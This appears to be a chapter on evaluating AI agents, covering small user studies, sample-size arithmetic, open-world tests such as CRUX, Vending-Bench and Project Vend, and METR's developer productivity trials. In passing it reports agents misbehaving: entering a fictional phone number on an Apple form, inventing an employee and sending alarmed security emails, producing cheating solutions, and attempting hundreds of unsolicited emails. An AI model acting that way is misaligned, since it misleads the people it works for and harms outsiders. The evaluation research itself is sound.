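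Most participants completed their tasks, which the researchers had kept simple. But 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected robot. When this happened, Operator generally froze without an error message. Some participants didn't realise anything was wrong, and others blamed their own computer's security settings. When Operator asked one participant to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, the participant misread this as a request for a person to make the slides, and complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."

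Shome and colleagues describe five barriers:

- People misjudged what the agents could do and what they needed to be told.
- The agents expected trust, for example with passwords, before they had earned it.
- They didn't adapt to how much each person wanted to be involved.
- They produced progress reports that many people found hard to follow.
- They often failed to recognise that they were stuck.

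A benchmark would have recorded the frozen browser as a failure but not shown that people blamed themselves for it. Their reaction suggests that a clear error message, which is easy to add, would help even before anyone fixes the cause.

The usability scores are weaker evidence. Between nine and 13 people rated each agent on each task:

| Task | Operator | Manus | Manus minus Operator (95% interval) |
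|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 | −10.8 (−21.1 to −0.4) |
| Budget | 84.2 | 71.2 | −12.9 (−32.6 to +6.8) |
| Slides | 69.8 | 90.6 | +20.8 (+5.4 to +36.2) |

Two of the three differences are statistically significant on their own, but only the difference for slides remains significant after the usual correction for making three comparisons. The test also assumes two separate groups, but seven people did the same task with both agents. Shome and colleagues recognise these problems and offer the figures as context rather than strict inference. They also suspect that novelty raised the scores, since participants were charitable even when tasks failed.

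The participants were 23 men and eight women, all in the United States, so other people might have run into different barriers. Operator has since become part of ChatGPT's agent, so the error count is for an earlier version of the product. Uncertainty about what the user should do and what the agent should do may last longer, because people will still have to hand over work and judge when to step in.

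### Simulated and real partners in Collaborative Gym

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel et al., 2024) tested agents that share a workspace with a person, where either can edit the document or send a message at any time. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a paper, and analysing tables of data. In the simulated condition, GPT-4o played the person in about 100 prepared cases of each task. In the real condition, 99 people worked with one of the agents in 150 sessions, 50 for each task. The researchers looked for people with relevant expertise or a current need, so some participants probably cared more about the result than people given invented tasks would.

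With the simulator, the collaborative agent delivered a travel plan within the limit of 30 steps in 73.5% of cases, compared with 87.3% for an agent that worked alone. The plans it delivered scored higher on average (0.667 against 0.591), but if missing plans count as zero, it falls slightly behind (0.49 against 0.52). The same happens in data analysis (0.39 against 0.40). With real people, every session produced a finished result, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the participants' own efforts to complete the task. A developer who had run only the simulation could have concluded that collaboration wasn't worthwhile.

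Participants then compared their session's result with what an agent had produced alone from the same opening request. They preferred their own for 86% of travel plans (95% interval 76% to 96%), 74% of data analyses (62% to 86%) and 66% of related-work sections (53% to 79%). The intervals account for chance variation but not for bias. People tend to favour work they have put effort into, and these participants could probably recognise theirs. A judge who didn't know which version was which would avoid this problem, but only the traveller knows whether a travel plan suits them.

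Three of the researchers also read 150 sessions from each condition and noted 26 types of failure. The types that were common with simulated users were mostly common with real people too (rank correlation 0.80). But agents misjudged the limits of their tools or data in 28% of real sessions and only 13% of simulated ones. These errors included failing to check whether a request was feasible, which happened in 13% of real sessions and 3% of simulated ones. Real people may ask for more things that the software can't do. A developer who relied on the simulator would underestimate how often agents fail this way, despite the high correlation.

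A follow-up experiment by Shao and colleagues shows why the order of conditions matters. In each of two tasks, 20 people first used a version in which person and agent had to take turns, then the original version. In both tasks, 14 of the 20 preferred the original. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time for one task alone, and about 2% for both tasks combined. But by the time participants used the original version, they had all practised with the same agent. More participants would make the preference more certain but would not show whether it came from the design or the practice. Starting half of them on the original version would have separated the two effects.

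### How many people take part

Researchers who recruit 12 participants are following custom more than calculation. In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) examined all 465 papers from the 2014 edition of CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. Twelve was the most common sample size, used in 57 of the 560 studies that reported one. The median was 18, and 70% of studies had fewer than 30 participants.

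Sample sizes depend heavily on the research method. In privacy research, *A Systematic Survey of Empirical User Studies of Unintentional Information Disclosure* (2025) found a median of 18 participants for focus groups, 20 for interviews and 390 for experiments.

Researchers sometimes use such counts to justify their own. Shome and colleagues cite the figure of 12 to defend using 31 participants, although Caine warns that a sample size isn't appropriate just because others have used it. Their better reason is research suggesting that new themes commonly stop appearing after 12 to 24 interviews, a point known as saturation. But saturation among keen chatbot users doesn't show that people who avoid chatbots have nothing to add.

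### The arithmetic of small samples

Suppose each of the lamp shop's 12 recruits makes one return with the refund agent, and ten succeed. The success rate is 83%, with an exact 95% interval from about 52% to 98%. Ten or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 52%, and ten or fewer would be just as rare if it were 98%. The agent might fail almost half of similar customers or hardly any. Even with 31 people, the interval is wide. In the study of Operator and Manus, 14 of the 31 met an error, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 64%.

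An agent that has never failed in 20 sessions could still fail about one customer in seven. If its failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 20 independent sessions is (1 − p)²⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 14%. To lower that limit to 1%, the shop would need 299 sessions without a failure.

Comparing two versions is also difficult. Caine calculated that a study in which 17 people try both versions has only a 49% chance of detecting a large effect. This may be too pessimistic, because 49% is the chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which statisticians usually call medium. For a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, the usual threshold for "large", the chance is about 87%. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people per group to compare success rates between groups.

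Small samples are much better at finding problems. If a problem affects a share p of people, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of people affected | 5 participants | 15 participants | 31 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 80% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 27% |

This calculation lies behind the common advice to test with five users. *A Guide to Evaluating the Experience of Media and Arts Technology* (2023) credits Nielsen and Landauer (1993) with finding that 15 participants reveal all the usability problems, or as few as five if designers test repeatedly. As the table shows, "all" can only mean all the common problems, because 15 people have only slightly more than an even chance of revealing a problem that affects one person in 20. Repeated rounds of five help because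 designers can fix the obvious faults after each round, so the next participants get far enough to meet faults that the obvious ones had hidden.

The formula needs care with agents because an agent can behave differently each time. A participant may miss a fault because the agent happened to do well in that session, so p depends on the agent's consistency as well as on the person. Someone also has to notice the problem, and several of Operator's users didn't. Finding rare failures with serious consequences, such as paying a refund to the wrong person, takes thousands of automated runs rather than a few more participants.

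### Are they too small?

Reviewers often reject studies because the sample feels too small. Caine calls this the "sample size fallacy" and argues that no threshold separates valid samples from invalid ones. Each additional participant adds some value, but less as the sample grows. Defenders of small studies add that most such studies don't try to estimate a rate. If one person mistakes an agent's request to sign in for a refusal to work, designers have reason to rewrite the request whether 5% or 50% of people would make that mistake.

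Studies with very few participants can also shape a design. *UXAgent* (2025) describes a system that tries out a usability study on simulated people before the researchers recruit real ones. Five professional user-experience researchers examined how 60 simulated shoppers behaved on a website and found the behaviour "not like real humans", because it was too detailed, but still very helpful for improving a study plan. An earlier paper on the system, also called *UXAgent* (2025), describes 40-minute sessions in which participants explored the data while thinking aloud, filled in rating scales and gave an interview. Five people can explain how they would use such a tool and what puts them off, which is what its designers need to know at this stage, but they can't show how many researchers would adopt it or whether its advice leads to better studies.

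The defence is convincing as long as researchers keep to these aims. It doesn't justify reporting a success rate in a paper's abstract, testing for a significant difference between two agents, or claiming that "users prefer" one of them. Caine makes a similar distinction, recommending that researchers plan statistical studies by calculating power, the chance of detecting a real effect, and interview studies by setting a criterion for saturation, the point at which further interviews add little new. Shome and colleagues mostly stay within these limits, because their main conclusions are about kinds of difficulty and they compare scores cautiously.

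Small studies can also suggest what larger tests should measure. Shome and colleagues propose recording how often users have to intervene, how long they take to recover from an error, and how often an agent stalls without detecting it. Most benchmarks don't measure these, but researchers could do so across hundreds of sessions once a small study has shown that they matter.

### Pilots and preliminary tests

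Researchers often call a small test a "pilot". In medicine, a feasibility study finds out whether a planned study can or should go ahead, and a pilot tries out a small version of it. DECIDE-AI's early live stage has a comparable role before a large trial. Researchers in human-computer interaction use "pilot" more loosely. In *What Do We Mean by "Pilot Study"*, Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos (2026) analysed 904 CHI papers containing the phrase. Only 22.3% gave detailed findings from the pilot, 31.9% gave minimal ones, and 6.1% gave none. These percentages are rough because a language model did the coding. When Ticona and colleagues checked the model's labels for where papers described their pilots, 53% to 73% were correct, depending on the group of papers.

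A pilot counts as a stage of the research if its result can change or stop the study that follows. The lamp shop might ask three people to try its refund task, find that two can't locate the order number, and rewrite the instructions before running the study with 12 new recruits. A useful report would describe the change and leave the three early results out of the final count, because those people followed different instructions.

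Calling a test "preliminary" or "small-scale" is less informative when the result won't affect what the researchers do next. Mushtaq and colleagues use both words for their test on five reviews, and they plan to add more reviews and try the system with real users. But they also conclude that the system "faithfully reproduces expert judgments", and they name no result that would have made them redesign it or stop. Their test does show that the system can work through a complete review in 15 to 20 minutes and produce scores that experts can check, which is a reasonable result for a feasibility study even without the 84% figure.

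## Single long tasks in real settings

Researchers can also test feasibility by giving an agent a single long job, such as running a shop or publishing an app. They leave it working for days or weeks, then read the record of what it did. Kapoor and colleagues place these open-world evaluations at the top of the five levels they describe. They surveyed ten examples from February 2025 to March 2026, with reported costs from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars.

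An open-world evaluation usually takes place in a live setting, like a field trial, but nobody does the same work without the agent for comparison. It has as few cases as a small user study, or fewer, but each case is a task rather than a person. Any people involved are customers or officials, and the researchers aren't studying their experience. Like a benchmark, an open-world evaluation measures what an agent can do, but it has no fixed scoring rule that others could apply to another agent under the same conditions. It may be most similar to a medical case report, which describes one patient in detail and can establish that something happens but not how often.

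### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues run a project called CRUX to carry out such evaluations regularly. For the first one, they told an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple because they were less interested in programming than in the paperwork: certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had its own virtual Mac, an email account, an account for storing code and an Apple developer account.

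The test counted as a success if the app appeared in the store. The team also counted how often people had to help, and separated unavoidable help from help that a better agent wouldn't have needed. The agent could ask for help at any time. The team told it that avoidable requests would count against it, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

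People stepped in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules or the test set-up. Someone had to sign in to the developer account, approve a security prompt that Apple prevents software from clicking, restart OpenClaw after a crash, and give permission for the release. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent couldn't find login details that the team had given it earlier. When a team member suggested reusing them, it found a stored access key in the expected place and carried on. Kapoor and colleagues regard this as a lapse of memory rather than a missing ability. That is fair when judging what an agent can do with help nearby, but an agent working unattended would have been stuck.

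The team noticed another error only when they reviewed the logs later. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent entered one reserved for use in fiction instead of asking the team for a number. Apple approved the app anyway. A benchmark that checked only whether the app was in the store would have counted the run as a success.

The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission took only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. The agent checked every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through, without instructions to save money, it began delegating the checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400. The $1,000 excludes set-up, which took about eight hours of staff time and $50.

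Apple's approval isn't strong evidence of quality. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store picture has visible formatting errors. Because Apple's reviewers raised no objections, the team couldn't see how the agent would respond to a rejection. Still, a spammer could do the set-up once and then submit many apps cheaply, so the team warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result.

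### A vending business in simulation and in an office

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, has run vending businesses both as a benchmark and in the real world. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives agents a simulated vending machine and $500, and charges them $2 a day. The agent emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and collects the takings, and GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies. A formula simulates customer demand, starting from each product's usual price and sales and adjusting for the agent's price, the weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer. The main score is the agent's net worth at the end.

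Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average over five runs. The one person who tried the task finished with $844 but completed only 67 simulated days, while Sonnet kept selling for 102 on average. Sonnet was also erratic. In its shortest run, it tried to stock the machine before its orders had arrived, announced that it was closing the business, and then tried to contact the FBI when the $2 fee kept leaving its account.

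Anthropic and Andon Labs then opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, although Claude Sonnet 3.7 was newer than the model that had performed best in the simulation.

Several of the agent's mistakes could not have occurred in the simulation, where customers never speak. Employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free items. When they asked for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without researching costs and sold the cubes at a loss. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent said only that it would consider the request. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get it free. For a time, it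 also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

The agent also lost track of its situation. Over two days, it described a conversation with an invented Andon Labs employee, promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer, and sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security staff when people questioned this. Vending-Bench had not shown that an agent would give away its profits in response to polite requests, but it had given some warning that an agent could become confused over a long run. The episode resembles the simulated agent's attempt to contact the FBI.

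The shop was partly simulated. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment. Many of the customers were AI company employees who enjoyed trying to make the agent misbehave, so a shop in an ordinary office might have been easier to run.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, but Anthropic had changed many things besides the model. The agent could now see what it had paid for its stock, had better research tools, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent managed it, and a third made merchandise. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing it for deals. Because there was no comparison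 shop, nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

The manager agent's results show how a single figure can mislead. Discounts fell by about 80% after the manager agent was introduced, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up revenue entirely. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite the manager agent.

The second phase also produced problems that a benchmark designer probably would not have anticipated. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. The shopkeeper offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After an unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted on the manager's name, it announced that an employee was now chief executive. *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tested the system persuaded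 it to give away its stock.

Andon Labs used some of this experience to revise the simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. Combining the two types of test this way is sensible because a live shop reveals unexpected problems, and researchers can then use a simulation to measure how different agents cope with them over repeated runs.

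Results in simulation and in real shops still differed in 2026. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year with an average of $11,182 while competing against two other models. This was the best result of the three, but Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the standard version, which has no rivals.

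Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna a real store to run in San Francisco. As KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes, Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It hired staff, but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after people reminded it of an attendance policy it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to an SFGate reporter's account, describes a store with no customers that was losing money fast.

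A store has to pay rent and wages and a vending machine doesn't, so the gap between $11,182 in the simulation and a loss in the store doesn't measure how much the simulation overstates agents' ability. But Vending-Bench has no employees, so it can't test whether an agent can manage them.

### Research questions without a published answer

A later CRUX experiment tested agents on scientific research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. For each paper, an agent received the main research question but none of the findings. It had six days, $3,000 for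 its own model use, additional computing power for experiments, and access to the web. Each paper's authors then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference.

The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers for blind peer review, but its decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer could also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

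Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw, wrote both papers, and the original authors rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the paper on data tables scored 1. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

The logs show how the agents reached such weak results. The agent working on personas planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and did not fundamentally change its approach in the remaining days. AI reviewers criticised both agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Their papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection.

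But the agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help. Before the results were known, Kirgis and colleagues asked their coauthors for predictions, and nine of 11 expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Collecting predictions is useful in a study with so few cases because it prevents a team from claiming afterwards that it expected the results.

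People intervened three times: to work around a fault in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for more readable drafts. All three interventions helped the agents, so they don't explain the rejections. The team also repeated the project on data tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. That agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. Its experiments were also too small, and it also contributed nothing new.

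The grading had obvious potential for bias. The reviewers were coauthors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that several of the evaluation's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team replies that the papers were unambiguously poor and that others can check the reviews and logs it has released. It also hopes to include people with opposing views in the core team for future evaluations.

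This reply is stronger for the unspent budgets and the excess pages, which don't depend on anyone's taste, than for the diagnosis that the agents lacked creativity. That diagnosis depends on taste, and the coauthors disagree about it. The result also covers only two papers, and the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in this kind of research.

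In the two CRUX experiments, agents did better at bureaucracy than at research. The difference in tasks is probably the main reason, but the graders' standards also differed. Apple approved an app with a broken switch, while the researchers applied the standards of a top conference.

### What one success proves

Critics can fairly object that an open-world evaluation often has a sample of one. Kapoor and colleagues reply that researchers need large samples to estimate average performance, but not to find out what is possible. If one agent has published an app, then agents can publish apps, at least with the same model, scaffold, budget and amount of help. That may be enough evidence for a company that has to prepare for spam.

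One success is weak evidence of reliability. If an agent succeeds in its only attempt, the exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 95%, the CRUX team would need 59 successes in a row. At $1,000 per run, these would cost $59,000 and add 59 unwanted apps to Apple's review queue. Reading the logs can't replace repeated runs, but it can suggest what would go wrong in them. An agent that forgot its login details and invented a phone number in one run will probably make similar mistakes in others.

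A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because it doesn't prove that a task is impossible. Before the shadow evaluations, the coauthors' median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that was the true rate, two independent attempts would both fail 49% of the time, so the two rejections are weak evidence about it. The faults are stronger evidence, because the same ones appeared in both runs and mostly recurred with a different model and scaffold.

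### Human help, rankings and chosen successes

Another objection is that readers can't tell how much of the work people did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the original idea as an agent running a business with no human input. But Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that its staff help with ordering and physical tasks when an agent asks, and Anthropic acknowledges that its agents still needed a great deal of human support. Such help can determine whether an agent succeeds. In one project in the survey, researchers asked two agents to train a model to work like a general-purpose computer. Both failed when working alone and produced solutions that cheated, but one succeeded with human guidance.

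Kapoor and colleagues accept that helping an agent makes the result harder to interpret, but they would rather record every intervention than forbid help. This still leaves some judgement calls, and they acknowledge that their decision to attribute OpenClaw's crash to the infrastructure rather than the agent was one.

They also fully concede that open-world evaluations can't rank agents properly. Vending-Bench, which repeats each test, shows why. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest average, but its worst run ended with $476, less than the $582 that the much weaker GPT-4o mini averaged. Researchers who ran each model only once could easily have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

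Readers may also see only the successes. If 20 teams each try a task at which agents succeed 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one team will succeed. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers who can afford it publish success rates for a given budget or number of attempts alongside the best result. These rates account for repeated attempts by one team but not for failures that other teams never publish. Announcing each task before the run would help more, because readers would notice if no result appeared.

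### Six recommendations

Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly every published open-world evaluation omitted at least one important element, such as a clear statement of what it measured or a public log. They make six recommendations:

1. Specify the ability under test and what a success would imply. Claude agents wrote a C compiler that could compile the Linux operating system's core, but users complained that it failed on "hello world", the traditional first program, without extra set-up. Admirers and critics were judging different things: whether agents can work productively for a long time, and whether the product is good enough to use.
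2. Allow people to help with incidental obstacles, and record when, why and how they did so.
3. Analyse the logs and publish them. Other researchers can rarely repeat the run exactly, but they can check the analysis and look for behaviour that the original team missed.
4. Monitor the agent during the run, for example with a second agent that flags anomalies. In AI Village, a long-running project in which several agents pursue shared goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Reading about this afterwards is too late for the recipients.
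5. Do dry runs to find faults in the scaffold and the plan. The CRUX team did two before the App Store experiment, stopping short of submission so as not to burden Apple's reviewers.
6. Report the cost, because agents often achieve more with a larger budget.

The recommendations can conflict with each other and with practical limits. Dry runs improve the set-up, but they are also practice attempts, so a team that reports only the final run makes the task look easier than it was. Teams also can't always publish their logs. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for one of their two projects because the original paper was not yet public.

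## Field trials with a comparison group

When Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a San Francisco store, nobody ran a similar store with a human manager, so the losses could have come from the agent, the location or the rent. In a field trial with a comparison group, people do their own work and researchers randomly choose which parts of it involve the agent, so they can compare results with and without it.

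### What to draw lots for

Researchers can assign tasks, sessions, people or whole teams to work with or without the agent. Suppose the lamp shop gives its refund agent to its staff as an assistant. If it randomly decides whether to provide the agent for each request, every employee handles some requests with the agent and some without. Both groups of requests then include fast and slow employees, so the shop can learn a lot from a few people. But employees will also use what they learn from the agent, such as a good way to word a refusal, on unaided requests, which makes the agent look less useful than it is.

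Online products often randomize by session, because software can randomly choose a version whenever a user opens a new conversation. The same customer might get the old version on Monday and the new one on Friday, and judge the new one by comparison with the old.

Assigning people avoids most of this carry-over, but the trial then needs more people because differences in skill no longer cancel out. Employees also share work. If half of them have the agent and it writes clearer notes in the customer records, the other half will read those notes too.

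The shop could prevent that by assigning whole branches, but few companies have enough of them. With six branches, there are only 20 ways to choose three for the agent. Even if all three did better than every branch without it, luck alone would produce such a complete split, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

### METR's trial with 16 developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) assigned tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study of 16 developers who contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on these projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

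Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. If so, they could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished the work as usual, sent it for review, made the changes reviewers asked for, and reported how long it had taken.

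The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The trial had 16 participants, no more than a typical small user study. It is still a field trial because the developers chose their own tasks and the finished code went into projects that other people use. It tested the effect of allowing developers to use AI, rather than the effect of any particular agent. When AI was allowed, developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of tasks and prompted no AI model in 16.4% of the screen recordings.

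Becker and colleagues measured time on tasks that the developers had defined before the coin flip. Other trials count output, such as lines of code or completed changes. AI can raise those counts without more work getting done, for example by making code longer or splitting one change into three. Studies also differ widely in what they measure. In a systematic review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different markers of developer productivity. A typical study used five of them.

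*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a much larger trial, in which AI assistance raised the productivity of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company by 26% on average. The gain was concentrated among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well showed little or none. METR recruited only developers of the second kind, so the two trials conflict less than their averages suggest.

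### Could the slowdown be an artefact?

The developers knew which tasks allowed AI and timed themselves, so their reports might be biased. Screen recordings suggest that any bias was small. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' own figures. Developers might also have abandoned the hardest tasks when they couldn't use AI, which would have made the remaining tasks without AI look quick. But among developers who didn't accidentally leave any assigned tasks unfinished, the slowdown was still 21%. Becker and colleagues found AI use in only three of 54 recordings of tasks that didn't allow it.

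They then examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

These explanations come from small subgroups and are easy to overturn. In one analysis, developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to work faster with AI, but that group consisted of a single person. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had also used Cursor extensively. Adding his tasks reduced the group's apparent gain from about 25% to roughly zero.

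The result applies to tools that are now old. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better models could speed up the same developers on the same projects.

### Why 246 tasks are not 246 independent cases

Because every developer worked both with and without AI, differences in their overall speed mostly cancel out, but differences in how much AI helps each of them remain. If AI slows one developer down because she already knows every file in her project, it will probably slow her down on most of her tasks, so her results on different tasks aren't independent of each other.

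Suppose n tasks come from G developers, about half of them with AI. On a logarithmic scale of time, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly:

4σ²/n + τ²/G

Here σ is the spread in task times after allowing for the forecasts, and τ is the spread in AI's true effect between developers. In METR's data, σ is about 0.63. With 246 tasks, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.08, or about eight percentage points. If τ were 0.3, the standard error would rise to 0.11, and the 246 tasks would give the same precision as about 130 independent ones. More tasks from the same 16 people would reduce only the first term.

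In simulations with 16 workers, 15 tasks per worker and a τ of 0.3, Lijo (2026, *Counting the Bandages*) found that 95% intervals calculated as if all tasks were independent contained the true effect only 88% of the time. Intervals from a jackknife, which recalculates the effect with each worker left out in turn and uses the spread of the results, contained it 95% of the time.

Lijo then applied the jackknife to METR's published data. The estimated slowdown stayed at 18.8%, but the interval ran from −0.2% to +41.6%, so it just included zero. When METR allowed for clustering by developer with a more common method, its interval ran from +1.6% to +39.0%. The two intervals are nearly the same, so they don't support opposite conclusions about whether there was a slowdown. Neither method suggests that AI's effect varied enormously between developers, though 16 people are too few to be sure.

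There is also an argument for not clustering by developer. Becker and colleagues note that they didn't choose the developers at random and that they randomized tasks, not people. Tasks are the right unit for estimating AI's effect on these 16 developers. To estimate its effect on experienced developers generally, the
right unit is the developer, and then it also matters that some of them came from METR's professional networks.

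The reanalysis also estimates the change in total hours. The 19% is an average of proportional changes, so short and long tasks count equally. If AI halves the time for a one-hour task and doubles it for a four-hour task, that average shows no change, but the developer has spent 8.5 hours instead of five. Lijo estimates that total hours in METR's trial rose by 24%, with an interval from 0.4% to 53%. A manager paying for the hours would want this figure. Without adjusting for the forecasts, the increase in total hours is 34%, partly because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly longer, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106 for the others.

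The trial can't show how often AI helped. Nobody did the same task twice, so nobody knows how long any of the 246 tasks would have taken under the other condition. An average slowdown could mean a small delay on every task, or large delays on a few and time savings on the rest. Lijo calculated that the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

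METR began a second trial in August 2025 with the same basic design but more developers and newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February, METR (2026) published data covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers returning from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

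METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helped. Some developers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", when the same work would take 20 hours by hand.

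Randomization can't fix this, because the developers chose which tasks to submit before the tasks were randomly assigned. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the others. Across all ten, AI saves a quarter of the time. If she submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will correctly find no effect on those five but miss the time AI saves across her work as a whole.

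The trial had other faults. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

The public data allow a rough guess at the size of the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a time saving of 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of the relevant work is missing, and the missing half resembles these favourable cases, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect and doesn't present the 20% figure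 as a best guess, because the saving on tasks that nobody submitted can't be calculated from the data.

METR listed several possible changes to the design. One is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more people would refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. Another is to give everyone the same task.

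METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published in November 2026, randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. All of them had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot is much more recent than the 2025 trial, but it compares two models on one task that the researchers chose. That makes it an experiment with real people rather than a field trial, and its result can't be read as AI's effect on a developer's ordinary week.

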